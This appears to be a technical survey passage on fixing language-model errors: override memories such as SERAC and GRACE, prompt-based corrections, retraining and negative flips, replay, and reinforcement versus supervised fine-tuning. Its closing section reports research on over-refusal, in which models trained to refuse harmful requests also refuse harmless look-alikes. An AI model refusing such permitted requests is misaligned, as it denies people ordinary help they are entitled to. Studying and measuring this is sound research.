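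Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, measured how often a CounterFact prompt is closer to a similarly worded prompt about a different subject than to its own paraphrase. In one of their examples, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" is closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". This happened in 11% of cases using the internal representations of Llama-2-7b, and in 46% using those of T5-small, a much smaller model.

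Semantic caches have the same problem on a larger scale. They store a chatbot's past answers and reuse them for similar questions, which avoids running the model again. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chat questions and 150,000 web searches through such a cache. The percentages below are shares of all requests.

| Similarity required | Chat: answer reused | Chat: wrong answer reused | Search: answer reused | Search: wrong answer reused |
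|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Even at a similarity of 0.99, about one in eight of the answers reused for searches was wrong. The true error rates are somewhat lower, because a human check found mistakes in the benchmark's labels for very similar questions. A list of corrections would also affect far fewer users than a cache does, since most questions resemble nothing on the list. But a question that does resemble an entry can get a wrong answer in the same way, because very similar questions, such as "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?", can need different answers.

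A strict threshold avoids most of these errors but leaves the stored answers largely unused. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that with a strict setting on pairs of Quora questions, 97% of matches were right, but the system found only about a fifth of the true matches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that carefully reviewed answers can go unused when the threshold is this cautious. The same could easily happen to reviewed corrections.

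Xin and Abouelseoud added a second check. When the similarity was neither very high nor very low, a small language model read the new question together with the stored answer and accepted or rejected the match. A perfect checker would have raised the share of reused answers by up to 21 percentage points for chat and 28 for searches without adding errors. A ready-made checker gained only 1 to 3 points on chat and did worse than a plain threshold at five of six settings on searches. After they fine-tuned the checker on labeled examples from each dataset, it beat the threshold at all 18 settings, by at most 7 points, so a good matcher may need its own fine-tuning.

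Loose matching has side effects on images too. As a comparison for their CIFAR-10 edits, Sinitsin and colleagues used a classifier that labels an image by looking up the stored images with the most similar internal representations. They corrected each mistake without changing the weights, by flipping the labels of the nearest stored images until the answer changed. With ten neighbors, each correction changed the test error by 1.76 percentage points on average, almost the same as their best plain fine-tuning (1.77). With 100 neighbors, the change was 1.05 points, but the classifier was less accurate to begin with.

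### SERAC

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier. It has three parts: a list of corrections, a scope classifier, and a small second model that answers in place of the original one. For each new question:

1. The scope classifier estimates, for every stored correction, the probability that the correction affects this question.
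2. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers as usual.
3. Otherwise, the second model reads the question together with the best-matching correction and writes the answer.

The second model handles questions that a correction affects but the stored answer doesn't fit. For example, a lookup table could only return the stored answer, "Andy Burnham", to a true-or-false question about Starmer.

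Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on corrections paired with questions, some inside the correction's scope and some outside it. They applied ten corrections at once to a T5 model with 770 million weights. The standard test used paraphrases and random questions. The hard test added true-or-false questions and questions about simple consequences of the corrections, and checked whether the corrections damaged answers to closely related questions outside their scope.

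| Method | Standard: success | Standard: other answers changed | Hard: success | Hard: other answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.4% | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| Lookup with a distance threshold | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| Correction added to the prompt | 48.7% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 2.7% |
| SERAC | 98.6% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 2.8% |

On the hard test, most of SERAC's errors came from matching questions to corrections. The classifier recognized 85.5% of the hard questions that a correction should affect, while the second model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the correction. In a separate fact-checking test, the classifier was right about only 70.6% of the hard neighbors. Many of those claims contained numbers, and the embeddings of "105,000 deaths" and "111,000 deaths" may be nearly identical. A slower classifier that processed both texts together, instead of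 comparing two embeddings, reduced the share of wrongly changed answers in that test from 24.7% to 7.4%.

### GRACE

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) put the lookup table inside the network. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that reaches a chosen layer when the model makes the mistake. The value is another vector, which gradient descent adjusts until the remaining layers turn it into the right answer. If a later input produces a vector at that layer within the radius of a key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the value. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged.

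The radii change as corrections arrive. If a new mistake falls near an entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In the invented example, suppose the UK entry has a radius of 0.4 and the developers add a correction for the question about Canada, 0.45 away. Both radii become 0.225. The UK entry no longer applies to "Who is the UK PM?" at 0.35, but it still applies to the question about 2025 at 0.20.

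Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 ZsRE corrections, one after another, to a T5 model with 60 million weights. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the right ones. The model's score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69, and its score on the corrected questions was 0.96. Fine-tuning on one correction at a time instead gave 0.56 on the original questions and 0.82 on the corrected ones. When they also periodically fine-tuned on all earlier corrections, the score on the corrected questions was 0.99, but the score on the original questions fell to 0.27. GRACE needed only 137 entries for the 1,000 corrections, because many of the corrected questions had the same answer.

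Rizwan and colleagues tested GRACE on 2,000 CounterFact corrections and found that its weakness is handling paraphrases. Locality here is the share of neighboring prompts whose answers stayed the same.

| Method | Llama-2-7b: paraphrases | Llama-2-7b: locality | GPT-2 XL: paraphrases | GPT-2 XL: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 85.1% |
| SERAC | 65.1% | 37.2% | 40.8% | 66.9% |
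| GRACE | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| PENME | 90.6% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 84.7% |

With the very small radius used here, GRACE behaved almost the same as an exact-match table. The fine-tuning on Llama was evidently poor, since it learned only 40.4% of the corrections, whereas the better-run fine-tuning described earlier learned nearly all of them.

### Newer designs

PENME, Rizwan and colleagues' own method, changes the distances instead of searching for a better threshold. It trains a small network to transform the model's internal vectors so that paraphrases move closer to their correction and neighbors move away. Each correction then gets its own threshold, which is the distance to its farthest known paraphrase plus a margin. After this training, no neighbors in the test set were closer than a paraphrase for Llama-2-7b, and the share of such cases fell from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small.

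PENME must be trained on example paraphrases and neighbors, and it benefits from the similarity between CounterFact's training and test prompts. In a more realistic version, the small network was trained on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then left fixed while new corrections arrived. On Llama, this version caught 81.8% of paraphrases with 87.1% locality on CounterFact, and 79.2% with 71.6% locality on ZsRE, whose questions look different.

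Two other designs combine overriding with training. MELO stores small sets of LoRA weights and switches one on when a question matches. WISE, as *MEMOIR* (2025) describes it, trains all the corrections into a second memory, and a router chooses between that memory and the original for each prompt. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* compared both with the older methods after 2,000 CounterFact corrections to Llama 3. The paper's own method, GEDIT, changes the model's weights by direct calculation.

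| Method | Reliability | Paraphrases | Neighbors answered correctly (21.3% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 60.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GRACE | 96.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| MELO | 92.4% | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| WISE | 82.3% | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| GEDIT | 98.4% | 68.4% | 20.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

The best weight edit handled paraphrases better than any override and did no more damage to neighbors. But AlphaEdit, another weight edit, ruined the model. An override that leaves the weights unchanged can't ruin the model, because the developers can always switch it off.

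WISE's results vary so much between studies that its place in this ranking is uncertain. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tested it on a version of the same model after 3,000 CounterFact corrections and measured 19.8% reliability and 13.1% on paraphrases. Fine-tuning with LocFT-BF reached 99.7% and 33.2%. Different settings probably explain the variation in WISE's results, since stricter scoring makes little difference on CounterFact.

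*EngramEdit* (2026) has the strongest recent result for a separate memory. Its method stores corrections in embeddings that the model looks up by n-gram, a short sequence of tokens. After 2,000 CounterFact corrections, 98% of 4,000 new paraphrases contained an n-gram linked to the right correction, and about 97–99% of those succeeded. The 78 paraphrases without such an n-gram accounted for half of all failures, so at least 96% of the paraphrases succeeded overall, although the test only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Damage to neighboring facts was concentrated in prompts that activated n-grams belonging to other corrections.

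### Corrections in the prompt

The software can also search the list for relevant corrections and add them to the prompt alongside the user's question. This still requires a matcher, but a false match does less harm. If a question about Canada brings up the correction about the UK, the model can ignore it because it concerns another country.

The prompt can also include examples of what should stay the same. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with a false edit that makes Spanish the official language of Brazil. The prompt may state both this new fact and that the official language of Canada is still English.

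Adding a correction to the prompt works only if the model uses it. In Mitchell and colleagues' test, this method succeeded on just 48.7% of the standard questions, even though the software found corrections with the same classifier as SERAC. The T5 model often answered from its weights instead. One remedy is LTE, a comparison method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026). LTE fine-tunes the model once to apply retrieved corrections, so later corrections need no further training.

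Putting a correction in the prompt works better than changing the weights for facts that follow from the correction, because the model can combine the new fact with what it already knows. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change the weights scored below 50% on the related facts in RippleEdits, and that prompt-based methods did better. Prompts also suit longer answers. When Rizwan and colleagues used PENME only to find the relevant correction and then added that correction to Llama-2-7b's prompt, the model's texts became slightly less repetitive and closer to the reference texts.

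Developers can skip the matcher and write the correction into the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. The model then has to judge when an instruction applies, so the correction's scope is imprecise and depends on the wording. "If asked about the prime minister, say Andy Burnham" could lead the model to give his name when asked about Canada's prime minister. "Andy Burnham has been the UK's prime minister since 20 July 2026" is safer, and the date also helps the model answer questions about 2025.

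In an early test of written instructions, Mitchell and colleagues gave BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 90 million weights, prompts containing the relevant instruction, such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative". The model scored 0.51 out of 1 for expressing the requested opinion, which is about chance. SERAC scored 0.99, with replies such as "i don't like bananas. they're too sweet for me". Today's chat models are far larger and trained to follow instructions, so they surely do much better, but this test can't show how much.

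Opinions on other topics stayed the same in that test because the software added each instruction only to matching questions. A system prompt, however, is part of the input to every question, so it could in principle shift any answer, just as a change to the weights could. Developers who correct a model this way therefore need to test neighboring and unrelated questions as carefully as they would after fine-tuning. Long lists also make every request more expensive, since 3,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would add 60,000 tokens.

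### Overriding compared with fine-tuning

Overruling the model's answer is better when a correction is urgent, when developers can say exactly which inputs it covers, or when they may have to withdraw it soon. Adding an override takes seconds or less, and with an exact-match table, developers only need to check the new entry. Fine-tuning can also be quick, at about 20 minutes for 3,000 corrections with LocFT-BF, but it may change any of the model's answers, so developers have to test the whole model again.

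Developers can undo an override by deleting it. To remove one fine-tuned correction, they would usually have to restore an earlier checkpoint and retrain it on the other corrections. Overrides are also easier to inspect. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that developers can detach GRACE's list from the model and see which entry produced which answer. SERAC doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the same trained editor worked on T5 models of several sizes.

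The main objection is that the fault stays in the weights. If the matcher misses a question, or another product uses the same model without the override, the old answer comes back. Overrides also often miss the consequences of a correction. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' example, GRACE can change a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, but its answer about the second-to-last pandemic won't change. *ManiEdit* (2026) found SERAC, MELO and GRACE inconsistent at recalling details from longer edited texts. In defence of overrides, fine-tuning often misses consequences as well, and a missed match leaves users no worse off than before. That may be acceptable for a single outdated fact, but it is much less so for a fault that appears in many forms, because no list of examples will cover them all.

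A second objection is that the list of corrections keeps growing. Storage is a minor problem, since SERAC uses about three kilobytes per correction, or 300 megabytes for 100,000. Delay can matter more. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower, though the delay did not grow with the list. On Llama 3, SERAC took 0.81 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.32 for a model with edited weights. Crowding is probably the most serious problem. In Rizwan and colleagues' tests, GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits, including paraphrases added to improve coverage, and some edits were lost as the entries' radii shrank to avoid overlaps.

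Entries can also become outdated. Once Burnham leaves office, a table entry with his name will overrule a newer model that correctly gives his successor's name. Developers can give entries an expiry date or move them into the weights. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, including the overrides, and then emptying the table. This would make corrections both fast and lasting, but the training could have the usual side effects.

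The third objection is that the matcher itself makes errors. *PRISM Edit* (2026) argues that these errors largely determine how GRACE and WISE behave on new inputs. A matcher can also get worse over time. Xin and Abouelseoud studied several years of customer-support messages and found that changes in the traffic made a fine-tuned checker harmful.

However, fine-tuned models make scope errors too. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow rules that applied only in certain situations. When they trained LoRA weights throughout the model, it correctly avoided applying the rule in 89.6% of similar-looking situations where the rule did not apply. When they instead taught it the meanings of invented words, the equivalent figure was only 39.7%, or 68.0% if they trained only early layers. An override's errors are at least easier to trace, because the software can record every match,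 and developers can then remove or narrow the entry responsible. A later section describes how OpenAI used prompt patches and Google removed photo labels as overrides.

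## Is it better to retrain, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint?

Retraining is rarely the best way to fix a few mistakes. It takes far more compute than fine-tuning, and the retrained model can get thousands of inputs wrong that the old one got right, including inputs unrelated to the correction. Its advantages are that it puts the correction into the weights, so it needs no matcher, and that the model learns the correction together with the data behind its other answers.

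### Three starting points

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge general collection of text takes most of the time and money. Final training on a much smaller set of examples then teaches the model to follow instructions or do a particular job. Since developers keep a checkpoint from each stage, they can add corrections in three ways:

- They can train from scratch, starting with random weights and using the whole dataset plus the corrections.
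- They can go back to the pre-trained checkpoint and repeat the final training with the corrections added.
- They can continue from the deployed checkpoint, either on the corrections alone or with replay, which mixes in earlier training data.

For a model of a given size, the computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose pre-training used 10 trillion tokens and final training 10 billion, and the developers have 3,000 corrections of 30 tokens each, which they go through five times. (These sizes are invented.)

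| Starting point | Tokens to train on | Data needed | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10 trillion | Everything | Any answer |
| Pre-trained checkpoint | 10 billion | The final training set | Any answer, though the model keeps its general knowledge |
| Deployed checkpoint, corrections only | 450,000 | The corrections | Mainly answers to similar inputs |
| Deployed checkpoint, nine old examples per correction | 4.5 million | The corrections and a sample of old data | The same, but less where the sample is relevant |

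Most companies can't retrain from scratch. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a few organizations have the resources to train a base model. Companies that build on someone else's model also rarely have its pre-training data.

Training from scratch may not fix the mistake. One corrected example about Andy Burnham would be a tiny part of the dataset, which would still contain years of news reports calling Keir Starmer prime minister. Developers would need to add many recent texts, preferably dated, or train on the correction more often than on other examples.

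### Negative flips

Suppose a retrained model raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on 10,000 test items. The net gain of 100 correct answers could come from fixing 100 wrong answers and breaking none, or from fixing 400 and breaking 300 that were right. Those 300 broken answers are called negative flips.

Published flip rates are not always comparable because researchers divide the number of flips by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by the number of test items, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old model got right. Both call the result the negative flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the number of errors the new model makes and calls the result negative flip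 impact.

| Flips as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All test items | 300 / 10,000 | 3% |
| The old model's right answers | 300 / 9,000 | 3.3% |
| The new model's errors | 300 / 900 | 33% |
| Flips expected if the models erred independently | 300 / (10,000 × 0.90 × 0.09) | 37% |

Yan and colleagues use the relative negative flip rate to compare models of different accuracy. Churn, an older and broader term, covers every changed prediction, including repairs and changes from one wrong answer to another.

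### How many answers retraining breaks

Retraining from scratch can change some of a model's answers even when developers haven't corrected any examples. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If replacing one copy with the other corrected half of those answers and made the other half wrong, it would introduce about 2,600 new errors in 50,000 answers.

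The table compares several kinds of update. The first three rows come from Yan and colleagues, the fourth from Echterhoff and colleagues, and the last two from Sheng and Lu. The tests are ImageNet, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

| Update | Test | Accuracy change, points | Broken, share of all items | Broken, share of old right answers |
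|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, same data, trained again from scratch | ImageNet | −0.05 | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| ResNet, trained from scratch on twice the data | ImageNet | +4.9 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet, final training repeated from a pre-trained checkpoint | iNaturalist | −0.4 | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | +0.2 | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
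| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12.2% | 29.3% |

Doubling the data repaired 8.9% of all answers and broke 4.0%, which is a good trade for most purposes. But a few corrections add almost nothing to a dataset, so retraining with them would probably give a result closer to the first row, breaking many answers and repairing about as many others.

Retraining from a shared pre-trained checkpoint did not prevent negative flips either. The relative rate on iNaturalist was 31.9%, about the same as the 30.5% for training from scratch on ImageNet. When Yan and colleagues added data and started from the old model's own weights, the new models still had negative flips.

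The language-model rows probably overstate the effect of adding corrections, because the developers also made many other changes between versions. Some of the right answers that were lost had also been unreliable. Llama 3 got only 32% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and Sheng and Lu found that flips on this test were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. Rates also vary widely between tasks. Qwen3 got wrong only 2.6% of the school mathematics questions that Qwen2.5 had got right, but an update of Mistral got wrong 55.2% of the harder problems that the old model had got right, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

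### Why similar training runs drift apart

Different random starting weights are only one cause of flips. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, took a partly trained network and continued training it twice. They kept the order of the examples and all the random choices the same, but in one run they gave 16 training examples some extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The distance between the two sets of weights grew exponentially. They also proved an upper limit on it:

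$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\le C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{s<T}\eta_s$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$, $S$ is the total learning rate over the run, and $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the loss. Adding a correction to the dataset is a small change of the same kind. Over a long training run, $S$ is large, and the effect of the correction can grow until training produces what is effectively a different model. A few fine-tuning steps keep $S$ small, which is a good reason to continue from the deployed checkpoint.

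### Keeping the old model's right answers

Copying the old model would avoid every flip but repair nothing. Yan and colleagues looked for a compromise by adding a second term to the loss, a method they call focal distillation:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_i\big(1+5\,c_i\big)\,D_i$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $D_i$ measures how far the new model's scores on training image $i$ are from the old model's, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right on that image and 0 otherwise. The new model is trained to match the old model's scores on every training image, with six times as much weight on images the old model got right. Ordinary distillation leaves out the $5c_i$ term.

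| Training the same ResNet-18 again | New model's error rate | Negative flips, share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Old and new models each an average of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging 16 networks evens out their individual mistakes, but every prediction takes 16 times as much computation. Focal distillation adds no computation at prediction time, and here it removed almost two-thirds of the flips with hardly any loss of accuracy.

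Focal distillation did less well when the new model was trained on twice the data. It reduced flips from 4.0% to 2.9%, but the new model repaired only 6.5% of all answers instead of 8.9%, so it lost about two repairs for every flip it prevented. Imitating the old model evidently preserves some of its mistakes, which is a serious drawback when the purpose of retraining is to correct them.

MUSCLE, a method from Echterhoff and colleagues, is for companies that add a small set of LoRA weights to a base model for their own task and have to train them again when the base model changes. After that, MUSCLE trains the new LoRA weights a little further. It trains the model to match the old model's output on tokens it predicts wrongly, and the output of the updated model without this extra training on tokens it already predicts correctly.

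In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model has fewer opportunities for flips. The relative rate fell from 52% to 41%, so about half of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than closer agreement with the old model. MUSCLE made little difference when the new base model was much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

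Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the questions most likely to have flipped. In three cases, Sheng and Lu sent it 10% of the questions, chosen by how much the two models' probabilities differed. This caught 27–31% of the flips, but accuracy clearly improved in only one case, by 1.8 points, on a programming test with just 17 flips. In the other two, the old model introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

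*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many right answers a model loses while learning to decline questions that an image can't answer. Its method, ReFrain, keeps the existing model and can only replace its answers with refusals. It uses other images to set how readily it refuses, which controls how many right answers are lost. This works for a model that answers when it shouldn't, but ReFrain can't correct a wrong answer.

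### Removing the data behind a mistake

Adding corrections leaves the cause of a mistake in the dataset. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, tried to find the harmful training examples and remove their influence. Their method starts by training the model briefly on some of its failures, paired with the right answers. Each training example $z$ then gets a score,

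$$r(z)=\log p(z\mid\theta)-\log p(z\mid\theta_{\mathcal F})$$

where $p(z\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label, $\theta$ denotes the original weights and $\theta_{\mathcal F}$ the weights after training on the failures. A positive score means that learning the right answers made the model doubt the example's label. If a failure teaches the model that a certain shape is a 7, for instance, a similar training image with the label "1" becomes less probable, which suggests that the label is wrong.

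To test this, Tanno and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training images, swapping 1s with 7s in MNIST and cats with dogs in CIFAR-10. They used half of the resulting failures to find harmful examples and the other half to check whether the repair also fixed failures it wasn't based on. Fine-tuning on the dataset without the harmful examples repaired many of the held-out failures and did little damage elsewhere. On MNIST, this worked better than removing every deliberately mislabeled image, because some other images were harmful too. In a related experiment, the method found a genuine labeling error, a 3 that MNIST's creators had labeled "5".

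They avoided retraining from scratch because the new model might differ drastically from the old one and lose other good properties. They also compared their approach with fine-tuning directly on the failures. Direct fine-tuning repaired more of the held-out failures, but accuracy on the remaining test images was lower by 6% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, even with a penalty on weight changes. The original model had classified all of those remaining images correctly, so every error on them was a negative flip. Training on the failures together with the cleaned dataset gave the best balance of repairs and damage.

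Tanno and colleagues call the combination's success a preliminary result, and it may be due as much to replay as to the removal of bad data. The combination mixed the failures with most of the original training set, but they did not test mixing the failures with the full, uncleaned set. Removing data is also the wrong fix for some mistakes. For example, the old reports about Starmer were accurate when they appeared, and a model without them would do worse on questions about 2025.

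Schioppa and colleagues tried changing labels instead of removing examples. For each mistake, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabeled them with the failed input's correct label, and fine-tuned for up to 50 steps on a mix of these examples and ordinary training data. On film-review sentiment, this corrected far more mistakes than relabeling random examples. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% and needed 6% fewer steps.

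The method may relabel many examples that were already correct. If the model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, the examples behind the mistake may be sincere praise, and the method trains the model to call them negative. The researchers checked for side effects on just 50 other inputs, too few to detect most of the damage to predictions on similar inputs.

The same study casts doubt on the more obvious plan of finding the examples responsible for a mistake, deleting them and retraining. With BERT, estimates of each example's influence predicted the effect of small changes well during the first few steps of further training, but no better than chance after longer training.

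### Replay

Replay adds a second term to the fine-tuning loss, so that training on a correction no longer ignores every other answer:

$$L=\ell(\text{correction})+\lambda\,\ell(\text{earlier examples})$$

The weight $\lambda$, or the number of earlier examples in each batch, determines how strongly training preserves the old answers. If a step toward "Andy Burnham" would make the model worse on an earlier example, the second term counteracts that step.

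Earlier experiments suggest that how well replay works depends on which examples are replayed. Replaying random facts protected many of GPT-J's answers about neighbors. Hartvigsen and colleagues replayed only earlier corrections, which did not protect the model's answers to the original questions. In the Outlandish experiments, most of each batch was ordinary text, yet the model still called sand "vermilion", probably because ordinary text seldom mentions the color of sand.

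Developers should therefore choose replay examples that resemble the correction, such as questions about earlier prime ministers and other countries' leaders, and add a general sample to protect the model's other abilities. The main obstacle is access to the data. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the pre-training data of open models that handle images and text is usually unavailable. Developers can instead write new examples or record the deployed model's answers before fine-tuning, as long as they check those answers are right.

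### Training on the model's own outputs

Several studies since 2025 have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of difficult mathematics problems in four ways. They tested each version on new problems of the same kind and on two skills the model already had, school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

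| Training | New problems | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 90.1% | 80.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3% | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Supervised, answers only | 30.3% | 21.8% | 57.2% |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 45.0% | 85.8% | 64.4% |
| Supervised, outputs of the reinforcement-trained model | 53.4% | 90.3% | 80.0% |

The training data seems to be the main reason for the difference. In the last row, the model forgot almost nothing after supervised training on examples from a version of itself.

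The main experiment used jigsaw puzzles, which the models could not solve at all before training. Reinforcement learning took 27,360 steps, compared with 200 to 4,100 for supervised training. After supervised training on answers alone, the smaller of the two models located only 6.1% of the objects described to it in photographs, down from 88.8%. After reinforcement learning, it still located 88.4%. Part of the drop came from a change of format, because the fine-tuned model often answered with a bare list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of labeled coordinates. The reinforcement runs also used a tenth of the supervised learning rate, but that can't explain the differences between the supervised runs, which shared the same settings.

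Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model's answers less. A task usually has many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning favors those the model was already likely to give, while supervised examples can pull it toward very different ones. *RL's Razor*, their paper, measures this change by the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. The larger the divergence, the more the model forgot about other tasks.

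They tested the idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The new task was to label a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" were both right for a picture of a 4. Supervised training on arbitrary labels of the right parity made the network worse at classifying clothing than reinforcement learning did. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. The researchers then calculated which correct labels required the smallest KL change, and supervised training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

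Other researchers agree that reinforcement learning forgets less but dispute the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods that trained on the model's current outputs retained more whether or not they used wrong answers. They argue that this counts against a rival theory, that reinforcement learning has an advantage because it also learns from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits the model's own outputs, but found that they have to be recent. Supervised training on outputs from the initial model caused severe forgetting, while refreshing the outputs from time to time caused little or none. According to Sheng and Lu, that study found KL divergence to be a limited and inconsistent predictor. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, that supervised training also teaches the style of the examples, which can shift other decisions even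 if every example is correct. Its proof covers only a simple linear model that produces one token.

These experiments taught whole tasks rather than single corrections. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching a fact the model doesn't know. If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 1%, a group of four sampled answers contains his name only about 4% of the time. In the remaining groups, all the answers are equally wrong, so there is nothing to reinforce. The puzzle models could start from zero because they got partial credit for each correctly placed piece, but a wrong name gets none. Reinforcement learning is better suited to mistakes the model sometimes avoids, such as errors in arithmetic or reasoning.

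For facts, developers can still apply the idea of making the smallest KL change. If they decide how probable "Andy Burnham" should become, the KL divergence on that question splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})=\text{a fixed amount}+\big(1-p_{\text{old}}(\text{Burnham})\big)\,L_{\text{nt}}$$

The first part depends only on Burnham's old and new probabilities, so training can reduce only the second. KLOD's $L_{\text{nt}}$ term penalizes shifting probability among the other answers, so supervised fine-tuning with KLOD's loss already pushes the model toward the smallest possible change on the corrected question.

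## Does training away a bad behavior spread to harmless requests?

Developers also fine-tune models to change their behavior, most often to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. Each corrected example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Fine-tuning on these examples often causes over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

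*OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for over-refusal, counts any refusal as a mistake if a safe and plausible answer was possible. Its examples range from "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" to a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Similar test sets include XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and PHTest, with more than 3,000 generated by a program. All of them consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which a model trained to refuse the harmful ones is most likely to refuse by mistake.

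### How refusals spread

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured how often three models refused harmless prompts after being trained to refuse harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then replied safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to about 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 66% of those from OR-Bench.

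The researchers also tracked the probability of a refusal on three prompts while training Qwen2.5-1.5B. One asked about "terminating people I don't like", one asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one asked how a hurricane forms. The probability rose and fell together for the first two. It also reached about 10% for a while on the hurricane question, although the training never required the model to refuse anything like it.

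To explain this, they measured gradient similarity, the factor $K$ in the one-step formula, among 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. They plot the values without stating them, but describe the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes as particularly high. It stayed roughly constant throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

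This measurement uses only the overall size of $K$, so a large value means that training on one prompt moves the scores on the other a lot, but not that it moves them toward a refusal. The look-alikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, so they may simply be easy to influence.

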